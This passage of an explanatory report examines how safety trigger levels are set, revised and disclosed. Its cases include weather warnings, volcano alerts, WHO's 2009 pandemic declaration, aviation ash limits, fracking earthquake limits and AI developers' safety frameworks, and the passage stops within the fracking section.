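# How safety thresholds are changed under pressure, and how the changes are disclosed

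## What a safety trigger level is and why it is fixed in advance

A safety trigger level, or threshold, is a value or condition that an organisation fixes in advance to trigger a stated safety action. This action is called the consequence. Someone must also make a determination, the formal judgement of whether conditions have reached the level. Weather services use such levels to decide when to warn the public, nuclear regulators use them to limit the risk from a reactor, and space agencies use them to decide how much fuel may leak before loading stops. Since 2023, several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published levels at which they promise to add safeguards to a model or withhold it. Acting on a trigger means losing money, time or credibility, and the people who would bear those losses often have a say in the level, the measurement or the determination.

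### The parts of a trigger

*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) examined the software that gave forecasters at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, a first suggestion for each rain warning. The study used rainfall records for the county of Devon from the winters of 2012–13 and 2013–14.

Rain forecast a day ahead was divided into four bands: up to 18 mm, 18 to 25 mm, 25 to 30 mm, and above 30 mm. A weather model ran 51 times from slightly different starting conditions, and the software took the share of runs in each band as that band's likelihood. If 15 of the 51 runs produced more than 30 mm, the likelihood was 29%. The trigger levels were likelihoods of 20%, 40% and 60%, which a table combined with the severity of the rain to give a colour. Where two bands gave different colours, the software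 chose the higher one. Each colour came with advice: "be aware" for yellow, "be prepared" for amber, and "take action" for red. Forecasters made the decision, weighing the software's suggestion against other models and their own judgement. The table belonged to the Met Office, which issued the warnings, so it could also change the rule for issuing them.

A change to any of these parts changes the trigger. Someone who watched only the 20% cut-off would miss a shift in the top rainfall band from 30 to 35 mm, which would suppress some warnings, as a higher cut-off would. Economou and colleagues also point out that the Met Office had not derived its table from an explicit estimate of the losses from a false alarm or a missed storm. Without one, an outsider cannot judge whether 20% was the right cut-off or whether 25% would be worse.

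Triggers also differ in what happens if nobody acts. With a warning trigger, the agency issues no warning until conditions reach the level, and then other people pay for most of the response. American forecasters issue more than 2,000 tornado warnings a year, about 70% of them false alarms, and firms lose sales and working time whenever they respond (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021, *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*).

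A shutdown trigger interrupts something already under way. During a test on 2 February 2026, engineers twice stopped pumping liquid hydrogen into the rocket for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, because leak rates at a fuelling connection exceeded allowable limits, according to NASA's *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal* (2026). CNN's *The fuel set to propel NASA's moon crew is notorious for leaking* explains that hydrogen ignites easily and that too much of it in one place could cause a catastrophic explosion. NASA could not complete the test and spent more than a week investigating and making repairs. In a repeat test with new seals in the connection, the hydrogen concentrations NASA measured stayed under the limits.

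A release trigger determines whether an activity may begin. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation with AI, reports that US nuclear operators need a licence to build or run a plant and must show that the risk of core damage stays below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A new plant therefore stays closed if nobody can tell whether it meets its licensing level, whereas a running plant tends to keep running when it is unclear whether it has reached its shutdown level.

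### The cost-loss rule

Weather researchers have used a simple rule to set such levels since the 1950s. Howard and colleagues trace it to a 1952 paper by Thompson. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability of harm.

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C | C |
| Do not act | L | 0 |

Acting costs C either way. Not acting costs L with probability p, so on average it costs p × L. Acting is cheaper when C < p × L, which rearranges to

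p > C/L.

The trigger level is the ratio C/L, where L is only the loss that the action can prevent. If a shutdown would prevent half of the possible loss, the trigger level is twice as high as it would be if the shutdown prevented all of it.

Suppose a shutdown costs 2 million and would avert a loss of 200 million. The trigger is 2/200, or 1%, because above that probability the expected loss exceeds the cost of stopping. At a 3% chance of harm, the expected loss from continuing to run is 6 million, so the plant should stop. Now suppose the operator pays the whole cost of the shutdown but would bear only 20 million of the loss, while neighbours, insurers and the state would bear the other 180 million. The operator's own trigger is 2/20, or 10%. At a 3% chance of harm, its expected loss is 0.6 million, so continuing to run is cheaper for it. When the chance of harm is between 1% and 10%, the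 operator and the public can agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to stop. Neighbours who pay nothing towards a shutdown have a trigger of zero and would stop the plant at any risk.

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, applied the rule to an evacuation around Mount Vesuvius, near Naples. They put the cost of displacing one resident for three months at about 8,000 euros. They based the value of saving a life on an earlier offer by Italian authorities to pay 30,000 euros, or about 8,600 euros a person, to any family that moved out of the danger zone. A long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implied about 860,000 euros per life saved, which they rounded down to 800,000. They then assumed that the evacuation order would save the life of one evacuee in ten. The trigger is therefore 8,000 / (0.10 × 800,000),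 or 10%, regardless of how many people are evacuated.

The one-in-ten figure is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from simulations in which a single pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and ash, hit 10% to 20% of the surrounding area. If the figure were 20%, the trigger level would fall to 5%.

Marzocchi and Woo also show that people can respond differently to the same odds. A volcanologist who fears the blame for a false alarm may want near-certainty before calling for an evacuation, while a resident may find a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow intolerable. Visitors have homes elsewhere and lose little by leaving, so their C is small and their preferred level is low. Residents may lose their livelihoods for months, and scientists may lose access to the volcano they study. Economou and colleagues allowed for such differences in their warning system by writing separate loss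 tables for the forecaster and the user. The Met Office's tool issued fewer high-level warnings than the system they built for a generic user. They took this as a sign that the tool might not suit risk-averse people.

Howard and colleagues surveyed nearly 500 firms in and near Dallas–Fort Worth, giving them the same hypothetical tornado forecasts at four probabilities. The firms had no common level at which they would act. When the forecast probability was 25%, 19% of firms said they would take costly protective action. That share rose to 51% at a probability of 50%, 64% at 75%, and 84% at 100%. These are stated intentions, and firms with more to protect have good reason to act earlier.

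The rule requires a trustworthy estimate of p and a monetary value for human lives, and Marzocchi and Woo acknowledge that the public dislikes pricing lives. It also minimises average expense, which suits frequent decisions better than a single catastrophe. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of alert thresholds at volcanoes, adds that agencies can identify the most valuable level only in hindsight, so they have to choose under uncertainty. In the same study, however, the best level stayed roughly the same across a broad range of plausible cost ratios, so disputes about the exact sums may matter less in practice than the formula suggests.

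### Why organisations set the level early

An operator can easily promise to stop while a shutdown is only hypothetical. In the plant example, the operator accepts the public's 1% level when it applies for its licence, because the licence is worth far more to it than avoiding a shutdown that may never come. Years later, the estimated chance of harm reaches 3%. Shutting down would now cost the operator 2 million, while its own share of the expected loss from continuing to run is 0.6 million, so breaking the promise would save it 1.4 million. The operator's goals haven't changed, but it already has the licence it made the promise to get. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The usual remedy is to make the promise harder to undo, for example by publishing it or by giving a regulator the power to enforce it.

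Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make the same argument about AI companies, which have strong incentives to argue after the fact that whatever risk they have estimated is acceptable. Setting the limit beforehand prevents this, but it also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which they have room to do where estimates rest on uncertain expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues propose remedies that include checks by regulators, outside assessors, and having different people estimate each step of a risk. For a biological attack, separate assessors might estimate ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, which makes the total harder to manipulate.

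The other reason to fix a trigger level in advance is time. Marzocchi and Woo want authorities to set quantitative, transparent rules well before a crisis, so that officials do not have to weigh lives against livelihoods for the first time during one.

### Good reasons for changing a level

New evidence is the clearest reason to change a trigger level, since an organisation that never revised its levels would keep its early mistakes. Marzocchi and Woo expected the Italian civil protection authorities to revise many of the figures behind their Vesuvius calculation, perhaps substantially. Behrens and Özcan report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to update their safety analyses regularly as new information arrives.

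Sometimes the measure is inaccurate. The Met Office's software treated the share of model runs as the true probability, so it counted a band of rainfall as impossible if no runs fell within it. Economou and colleagues found that the raw forecasts were unreliable and that warnings based on them led to higher losses. A better conversion from model runs to probabilities would change how often forecasters issue warnings without changing the 20% cut-off.

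The organisation may also have misjudged the threat. Koessler and colleagues warn that AI companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm without considering how likely that harm is. This can make the trigger level too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model and society may strengthen its defences. The level would be too loose if the organisation overlooked a route to harm.

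A sound reason for revising a rule need not justify every part of the revision. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket licensing rules once limited the risk from each of three launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure) to 30 in a million. To simplify licensing, a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined later replaced the separate limits. Koessler and colleagues call the overall level about the same, and it is close, since the three old limits total 90 in a million. But if the three risks add up, every launch that passed the old test also passes the new one, while a launch whose only risk is 80 in a million from debris fails the old test and passes the new. The aim of simplifying licensing explains why the limits were combined, but not why the total rose from 90 to 100 in a million.

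### Thresholds in AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. It is built from if-then commitments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as protocols that trigger a specific response when a model reaches a predefined capability. For example, if tests find that a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors its use in real time.

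Bengio and colleagues list twelve such frameworks. Seven are in the table, and the other five are from NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that Bengio and colleagues describe.

| Developer | Framework | Examples of levels | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | High; Critical | Safeguards and security controls at High; a halt to further development at Critical until safeguards meet a set standard |
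| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | AI Safety Level 3 | Stricter deployment standards, security standards or both |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds | Security and other mitigations |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | High; Critical | No release at High; a stop to development at Critical |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | High or Critical | Further review and mitigations |
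| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Critical capability thresholds | No public deployment without mitigations |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities | Heightened safeguards for high-risk scenarios |

Most of these are capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework requires action. Koessler and colleagues use the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI equivalent might cap the percentage-point increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage. Bengio and colleagues note that AI frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative limit of this kind.

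Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm it will cause, because there is little incident data and no settled method for estimating harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first set a limit on risk, then model how capabilities could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold where the risk would exceed the limit. The company would then rely mainly on the capability threshold in day-to-day decisions. The recommendation deliberately leaves room for judgement, so a company that finds a capability threshold allows more risk than it meant to accept might still keep it because the capability brings large benefits or the risk estimate looks unreliable. This discretion is hard to avoid when the estimates are so poor, but it also means that the risk limit is not binding.

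Who sets and applies a trigger level matters as much as the level itself. In the four older industries that Behrens and Özcan compared, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies must demonstrate that they meet it, and inspectors check. The two researchers found that AI developers mostly governed themselves and defined both conditions and responses loosely. The same company could choose the test, run it, set the level, judge the result and rewrite the policy. The European Union and California have since introduced transparency requirements. Deciding whether a model would "meaningfully help novices" also takes far more judgment than deciding whether 30 mm of rain has fallen.

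### Five ways of escaping a trigger

The operator with a 1% limit and an estimate of 3% can fix the plant, shut it down or look for a way round the trigger. There are five such ways, and four of them leave the published figure of 1% unchanged.

- Move the level. The regulator agrees to raise the limit to 5%.
- Grant exceptions. The limit remains, but the operator obtains a waiver, which is permission to proceed in a particular case although the rule, left unchanged, says stop. The plant runs until its next scheduled maintenance.
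- Redefine what counts. Fires no longer belong in the calculation, and the estimate drops to 0.8%.
- Change the consequence. Crossing 1% now leads to a management review instead of a shutdown.
- Dispute whether the plant has reached the level. The operator argues that a sensor is faulty, or that engineers need another month of data before anyone can say that the risk is above 1%.

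## Warning levels: how agencies negotiate when to raise an alert

Since 2006 the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors American volcanoes, has used one set of alert levels for the whole country. Airlines and pilots get a colour (green, yellow, orange or red), and people on the ground get a word (normal, advisory, watch or warning). When the USGS introduced the system, it stated that scientists should base the level on the volcano's activity. This criterion leaves out how many people live nearby and the losses an alert would cause them, but the scientists who set the level have found both hard to ignore.

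### How observatories choose a level

*Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (Fearnley, 2013) is the first evaluation of how scientists decide on an alert level in practice. Fearnley's doctoral thesis, *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (2011), describes the fieldwork in more detail. She spent six weeks at three of the five USGS volcano observatories in 2007 and twelve weeks at all five in 2008. She sat in on meetings, read internal emails and held 93 interviews with scientists and with people who act on alerts, such as air traffic officials, emergency managers and US Forest Service staff. The interviewees were anonymous, and she spoke to most of them twice. Interviews like these show the range of opinion better than how common each opinion is, and she had only three for Yellowstone.

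At the Cascades observatory in Washington State, Fearnley watched scientists decide whether to lower the alert level for Mount St Helens from yellow to green. Nearly all the staff attended, and colleagues from the University of Washington joined by telephone. Each group of specialists presented and interpreted its data, and the others asked questions. Nobody used a formula or a probability model. Many of the scientists thought the volcano was no longer active, but some of the data suggested otherwise. The scientist in charge, who runs the observatory and has the final say, kept the level at yellow and planned another review in a month.

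Nearly every USGS scientist Fearnley interviewed discussed how risk to people and property affects the choice of alert level. The effect is clearest in aviation, where many airlines fly around a volcano once it goes to orange or red, so they buy extra fuel and burn more to carry the added weight. One scientist in Alaska said that some erupting volcanoes never reach orange or red because they pose little danger to aircraft. A scientist in the Cascades described the opposite effect, in which the observatory may leave the colour unchanged after a small burst of activity that affects nobody, but has to respond to the same burst if a pilot reports it.

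Emergency managers often tie their own plans to particular alert levels, so raising the level can set off a response that the scientists do not control. A scientist in charge who expects that response to be too drastic for the event may hesitate to issue a watch. Going to orange or watch also burdens the observatories, which, except in Hawaii, must then staff the office around the clock and put their normal work on hold.

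Local business interests can also affect when an alert is raised. In 1997 the scientist in charge at Long Valley, a volcano beside the Californian ski town of Mammoth Lakes, nearly raised the level to yellow the week the town was due to host a women's World Cup downhill race. The scientist waited a few hours, and the unrest subsided. According to Fearnley's account, the scientist considered the race, but it did not decide the matter. If the volcano had become more active, the USGS would have taken the blame for a late warning.

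Some scientists denied that such pressures could change a level. A senior scientist in Alaska said that if a volcano needed to be at orange, it would go to orange whatever the economic effect on users. Readers cannot tell from the interviews how often scientists keep to this principle, because the published level stays the same while a scientist delays an alert for a few hours.

### Why scientists keep the final say

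Long Valley had detailed written criteria for its colours, covering earthquakes and ground movement, with fixed waiting periods before staff could lower the level. The scientist in charge still made the final decision, partly because nobody had enough records of what the volcano does before it erupts. One scientist compared the problem to heart disease, where doctors may know what share of a population will have had a heart attack by the age of 63 but cannot tell from that whether a particular patient will. A manager in the USGS volcano programme told Fearnley that "there is no magical threshold at which at some point the volcano erupts".

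Even if scientists read the volcano perfectly, an alert colour would not be enough for every user to decide what to do. Orange can mean that a dangerous eruption may be coming or that a fairly harmless one is already happening. A commercial pilot used to Alaskan volcanoes once flew to Hawaii while Kilauea was at orange and expected ash warnings or a diversion. He received neither and landed normally, because Kilauea was producing only a small plume that affected low flights close to the volcano. The same national colour also has to serve users who would want different trigger levels under the cost-loss rule, such as an airline and a park ranger.

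These are good reasons for discretion. A scientist who knows the area can avoid triggering an evacuation plan for a harmless event, and can warn people early in a valley that a mudflow would reach within minutes. Fearnley favours going further and having scientists and users deliberate together, because scientists understand the volcano and users know who is in danger and what they can do about it. Only scientists and partner agencies took part in the Mount St Helens meeting, so most users' needs were described by others.

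The history of Long Valley supports setting alert levels locally. In 1982 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that the USGS was about to issue a notice of potential volcanic hazards there, before the agency had told county officials. Residents were furious, and businesses feared for the ski resort. In October 1983 the USGS replaced its three levels of notice with a single formal warning from its director. Fearnley attributes the change to political pressure, though the most specific claim, that friends of the US president intervened, is a rumour that one scientist passed on. The new procedure was slow. Mauna Loa in Hawaii began erupting on 25 March 1984, but the director's formal warning did not appear until 29 March. Individual observatories then developed their own alert levels and let the scientist in charge decide.

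Consultation can also cause delays. A Forest Service official in the Cascades described state emergency managers and scientists revising the wording of an announcement before the observatory issued it. The official thought this was dangerous because people near the volcano needed to know immediately that something had changed, and the exact wording could wait. Aviation users wanted levels to change more often, while scientists worried that frequent changes would confuse people.

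In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, Papale makes the more basic objection that alert levels imply an ability to predict eruptions that volcanologists are not confident enough in their knowledge to claim. This problem affects fixed criteria as much as discretion, and more discussion among scientists would not remove it.

Discretion also makes the system harder to check from outside. One Cascades scientist said that staff step up their own response before they raise the public colour and relax before they lower it. So when a volcano's public colour is green, an outsider cannot tell whether it is quiet or the scientists are waiting a few more hours before raising the colour. Fearnley points out that quantitative methods leave an audit trail. Dated minutes recording the data, the options and the reasons for each decision would leave one too, and the scientist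 in charge could still have the final say.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, faced a similar problem with far more money at stake. In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, commonly called swine flu, began to spread between countries. WHO had introduced a scale of six pandemic phases in 1999 and revised it in 2005 and 2009. Phase 6, a pandemic, required community-level outbreaks in at least two of WHO's world regions. Doshi explains in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011) that, unlike hurricane categories, the phases indicated how widely a disease was spreading rather than how severe it was.

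WHO described a pandemic to the public in more frightening terms. Since 2003, a sentence at the top of its pandemic preparedness page had described "several simultaneous epidemics worldwide with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter, WHO removed that part of the sentence, leaving only the statement that a pandemic may occur when a new influenza virus appears to which people have no immunity.

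In the same month, member states asked WHO to consider severity before it declared phase 6. Their concern was understandable, because the declaration would activate some of the advance contracts governments had signed to buy vaccine. According to Doshi, WHO briefly considered adding a severity index to the phases but decided it would be too complex. WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, after finding that the virus met the criterion for spread.

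A severity condition would have been difficult to apply at the time. Most people who caught the virus did not need hospital treatment, but early reports from hospitals were alarming. Of 899 patients admitted in Mexico between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. These figures come from an outside review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, whose report was annexed to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). The committee concluded that severity remained very uncertain through the middle of 2009, well after governments had to order vaccine. It still criticised WHO for lacking a consistent and understandable measure of severity, because the public and governments needed one whether or not the rule included it.

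### The accusations and WHO's reply

The pandemic turned out to be much milder than experts had predicted. In June 2010, Cohen and Carter reported in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, published in the medical journal BMJ, that key scientists who advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the advice. WHO had never publicly disclosed these ties. A BMJ editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, cited a JP Morgan estimate that drug companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion from vaccines alone, and claimed that WHO's key decisions were far from free of commercial influence.

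A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly approved its own critical report the same week. CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* summarises the committee's complaint that the response had wasted public money. The Council of Europe also cited the edited web page as evidence that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one without showing that the disease was severe.

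Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, denied the charge of commercial influence, writing that "at no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (quoted in Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). WHO replied that the words deleted from its web page had never been part of the formal definition, that it had never sent them to member states, and that they had only been on the site for some months. It had applied criteria about the virus and its spread, which it called "hard to bend".

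Doshi checked that account and found part of it wrong. The sentence had been at the top of the page for more than six years, and it matched how WHO had described pandemics in its policy documents. People who thought "pandemic" meant a deadly disease had learned this from WHO. A 2005 WHO publication, for example, predicted many deaths and great economic and social disruption.

The Fineberg committee accepted WHO's main defence. It treated the official definition as depending only on spread and saw the edit as an attempt to make the web page match it. But it found that WHO had made the change "without notice or explanation", which invited suspicion that the definition had been secretly changed. It also found that WHO's reluctance to admit its part in the confusion made matters worse.

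The committee found no evidence that companies had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions, and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence either. WHO had set up the committee, which is a reason for caution, although its members had full access to internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and companies. The BMJ's findings about undisclosed payments are compatible with this conclusion, because a payment gives an adviser a conflict of interest but does not by itself show that the advice changed.

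### The rule, the description and the decision

Much of the argument mixed up three separate things that all changed in 2009: the criteria for a phase, the way WHO described a pandemic to the public, and the decision to apply the criteria to this virus.

| | Earlier position | Later position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rule | The virus had to be a new subtype | A new mixture of existing influenza viruses was enough | 2009 revision of the guidelines |
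| Public description | Worldwide epidemics with enormous numbers of deaths and illness | A new virus to which people have no immunity | 4 May 2009 |
| Decision | Phase 5 | Phase 6 | 11 June 2009 |

The Council of Europe was right that WHO had changed its wording, but the deleted words were not a criterion for the declaration. If WHO had kept them, the phase 6 criterion would have been the same on 11 June, though the declaration would have looked odd beside a description of enormous numbers of deaths. Besides severity, the edit removed the mention of simultaneous epidemics around the world, so the new sentence lacked the element of spread on which WHO said its definition depended. This fits poorly with the Fineberg committee's view that WHO was making the description more precise.

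The formal rule had changed in how new a virus had to be. Doshi reports an analysis by another researcher, Gross, who concluded that the 2009 virus would not have counted as a pandemic virus under the 2005 guidelines, because H1N1 was not a new subtype. The 2009 guidelines required only a novel "reassortant", a virus that combines genes from different influenza viruses. On that reading, this change made the declaration possible. WHO could truthfully say that it had not removed a severity test from the phases, but when it defended itself by saying it had applied clear criteria, it did not mention that the criteria had changed.

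Doshi also disputes that an official definition existed. He found that WHO's guidelines defined the phases, but that none of the three editions formally defined pandemic influenza. The Fineberg committee, however, referred to an official definition based on spread. The disagreement matters because WHO repeatedly assured people that "the definition" had not changed but did not give them one they could look up.

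The Fineberg committee rejected the claim that WHO had rushed to declare phase 6. It found that WHO had delayed the declaration until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. This counts against the theory that WHO wanted to trigger vaccine contracts as soon as possible. It also suggests that the criteria left more room for judgement than "hard to bend" implies. If the virus had already met the written criterion, waiting for undeniable evidence raised the standard in practice, as the member states wanted.

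A dated public record could have settled several of these disputes in 2009. On the formal rule, it would have shown the 2005 and 2009 criteria side by side, with the date WHO agreed to change "subtype" to "reassortant" and the reason. Readers could then have seen whether WHO made the change before the new virus appeared, and Doshi would not have had to compare the editions himself.

WHO could have adequately disclosed the edit to its web page in a note of two or three lines giving the old sentence, the new sentence, the date, the reporter's question that prompted the edit, and a statement that the phase criteria had not changed. WHO could not then have claimed that the old wording had been online for only some months, and its critics could not have presented the edit as a change to the criteria. Without such a note, Doshi traced the old sentence to a February 2003 copy in a web archive. The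 same problem arises when AI developers replace a policy file without giving it a new version label.

The decision needed the fullest entry because it involved the most judgement. A useful record would have listed the evidence of spread in each region, the advice WHO received, its answer to the member states' request about severity, and the advisers' names. WHO kept the membership of its Emergency Committee secret to protect members from outside pressure. It consulted only some of them about the move from phase 4 to phase 5. Five members and one outside adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, but WHO thought none serious enough to exclude them. It published the names and declared interests on 10 August 2010, the day it declared the pandemic over.

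## Raising a stop level when industry objects: volcanic ash and fracking earthquakes

In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull drifted over northern Europe. The international rule was that aircraft should avoid volcanic ash, however thin. British officials closed UK airspace, replaced the rule with a numerical limit five days later, and doubled that limit the following month.

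By contrast, the British government refused to raise the earthquake level at which fracking companies had to stop pumping, although two companies said it could put them out of business. In both cases the industry argued that the level was stricter than safety required. Whether the industry was right depends on the evidence behind each level.

### A rule for empty skies

The ash rule came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), quotes it in *A history of ash and aviation* as "regardless of ash concentration — avoid, avoid, avoid". The rule grew out of incidents such as one in 1982, when several engines failed on a British Airways flight over Indonesia.

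Obeying the rule usually cost little, because most eruptions affect quiet airspace where aircraft can fly round the ash. In the cost-loss rule, C, the cost of a detour, was so small that even a tiny chance of engine failure justified one. Europe had no room for detours, so the same rule meant grounding almost all flights.

On 15 April the ash reached Scotland, and NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, stopped handling commercial flights in the affected airspace from midday. Other European countries did the same. The CAA's *Report of Proceedings* (2010) cites estimates of more than 100,000 cancelled flights and losses of about €1.4 billion for the airlines alone.

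Hours before UK flights resumed, British Airways complained publicly that most European countries had opened their airspace while Britain's remained effectively closed. The CAA's chief executive denied that airlines had pushed the regulator into its decision. In a CAA statement, he said the regulator had led the research itself and had "achieved what often takes years in 96 hours". Theresa Villiers, a minister in the government that took office in May, told Parliament that avoiding ash completely could not have been a long-term solution in such congested airspace, according to Parallel Parliament's *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010).

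### Five days to a new limit

The CAA needed the engine manufacturers' agreement. On the last day of the closure, the CAA (2010) explained that the restrictions were based on the manufacturers' guidance that engines should not be exposed to any ash. From 16 April, the CAA held conference calls with almost 100 organisations. A research aircraft measured the ash, and a British Airways jet without passengers flew the same path behind it. Engineers inspected engines before and after the flights.

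For several days the manufacturers would not agree on a safe ash density. On 18 April they asked for more data on how much ash aircraft were likely to meet. On 19 April European transport ministers agreed to divide airspace into zones according to ash density. The manufacturers agreed on a safe density on the afternoon of 20 April, and the CAA's board met 45 minutes later and approved the limit. UK airspace reopened at 22:00, and nine engine manufacturers publicly supported the decision. This account comes from a CAA briefing dated 14 May 2010, which the regulator's information rights officer, Stephen (2016), later sent to a student who had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

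Under the new limit, aircraft could not enter airspace with more than 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. Between 0.2 and 2 milligrams they could fly with extra inspections, and below 0.2 they could fly as normal. Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic across much of Europe, added a buffer of 60 nautical miles (about 110 km) around the no-fly zone. On 10 May the CAA dropped the buffer after examining two more weeks of data. This shrank the closed area, but anyone following only the 2-milligram limit would have missed the change.

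Later in May the UK and Irish authorities doubled the limit. FlightGlobal reported that aircraft could now fly in ash of between 2 and 4 milligrams for a limited time. Each airline had to work out that time with the makers of its aircraft and engines, and assess the risk to its own fleet. The CAA had derived the new densities with the manufacturers and the US Federal Aviation Administration.

### What the engine evidence was worth

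The briefing that Stephen released describes the old zero limit as "not based on hard scientific evidence". That was fair, since nobody had established a safe concentration. But the evidence for the new limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre was also thin. The engine maker Rolls-Royce had plotted past encounters with ash on a chart, later known as the "Safe-to-Fly" chart, which guided decisions in 2010. Rolls-Royce placed two of the most important points, the 1982 British Airways flight and a 1989 KLM flight, at about 2,000 milligrams per cubic metre, a thousand times the new limit.

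Clarkson, Majewicz and Mack (2016), in *A re-evaluation of the 2010 quantitative understanding of the effects volcanic ash*, re-examined both flights and concluded that about 200 milligrams was more plausible. The limit was therefore a hundred times lower than the concentrations on those flights, rather than a thousand times lower, and the board had approved it on an estimate that was probably ten times too high.

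The 2010 estimates came from calculations of how fast ash erodes an engine's compressor and how fast molten ash builds up in its turbine. *The Impact Volcanic Ash has on Jet Engines* (Clarkson, 2013) put the uncertainty in how long an engine would keep working at more than a factor of ten. A research programme that substantially reduced this uncertainty would have cost over £15 million.

According to the CAA's timeline, instruments on the test flights found low levels of ash, so an undamaged engine was little evidence of what 2 milligrams would do. The flights were more useful for checking the Met Office's forecasts of where the ash was. In October 2010 the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (2010) was still urging regulators to fly test aircraft through eruptions around the world and inspect them afterwards.

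The one piece of operating evidence FlightGlobal reported for the May increase was that the CAA had received no mandatory reports of damage "at that level". The article does not specify the level. If it was 2 to 4 milligrams, a lack of reports was to be expected, because the no-fly rule had kept most aircraft out of such ash. If it was below 2 milligrams, the lack of reports was not direct evidence about ash at 4 milligrams. Clarkson and Simpson, in *Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions*, also suspected that at least half of all ash encounters go unreported.

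### Counting time as well as concentration

Clarkson and colleagues also proposed a new chart that plotted each encounter by how long the engine had spent in the ash as well as how dense the ash was. Clarkson (2017), in *Volcanic Ash and Aviation*, set out the position that Rolls-Royce then adopted, which measures exposure as a dose:

dose = ash concentration × time in the ash

Rolls-Royce concluded that its Trent and RB211 engines could spend 120 minutes in air containing 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre without a significant loss of safety margin. That is a dose of 14.4 g·s/m³ (0.002 g/m³ × 7,200 s). A limit set at that dose would allow 60 minutes at 4 mg/m³ or 600 minutes at 0.4 mg/m³.

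The April 2010 rule set no time limit below 2 milligrams per cubic metre. An aircraft could have spent ten hours in ash just under the limit and received a dose of about 72 g·s/m³, five times the Rolls-Royce figure. This is an extreme case, because Clarkson and Simpson note that encounters in service tend to last no more than a few tens of minutes. But an engine can build up a dose over several flights, which is why the extra inspections mattered. The looser rule that the CAA introduced in May was better designed in this respect, because the zone it added had a time limit.

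The dose figures are also uncertain. In March 2017 Clarkson and Simpson put the lowest dose that might affect safety at about 6 g·s/m³, equivalent to 50 minutes at 2 milligrams per cubic metre. By the end of May, Rolls-Royce was accepting 14.4 g·s/m³. The higher figure applies only to Trent and RB211 engines and assumes that operators take every measure to protect them. The lower one was a cautious boundary based on many types of engine. Clarkson and Simpson had only 24 encounters and tests, nine of which involved sand or dust instead of ash, and considered the sample too small for a reliable statistical estimate.

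Clarkson conceded that the urgency of 2010 had led people to use these concepts before they understood them in depth. But the CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace* still divides airspace at ash concentrations of 0.2, 2 and 4 milligrams per cubic metre, and UK airlines need a safety case accepted by the CAA before they can fly in concentrations above 2 milligrams. European certification rules now require engine makers to declare how much ash a new engine can tolerate, but set no minimum.

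### Why the fracking limit was 0.5

Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, means pumping fluid into rock at high enough pressure to crack it and release gas. In 2011 Cuadrilla, a British energy company, fracked a shale gas well at Preese Hall, near Blackpool. Instruments detected 50 earthquakes. The two largest were a magnitude 2.3 on 1 April and a magnitude 1.5 on 27 May. Cuadrilla suspended work and commissioned studies, and the government asked three specialists to review them.

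The magnitudes are on the local magnitude scale, written ML. This takes the logarithm of the amplitude of ground motion and corrects it for distance from the earthquake, so each whole step means ten times the amplitude. For two earthquakes measured at the same distance:

amplitude ratio = 10^(difference in magnitude)

A magnitude 1.5 earthquake has 10 times the amplitude of a magnitude 0.5 earthquake. Going from 1.5 to 2.9 multiplies the amplitude by about 25 (10^1.4), and going from 0.5 to 2.9 multiplies it by about 250 (10^2.4).

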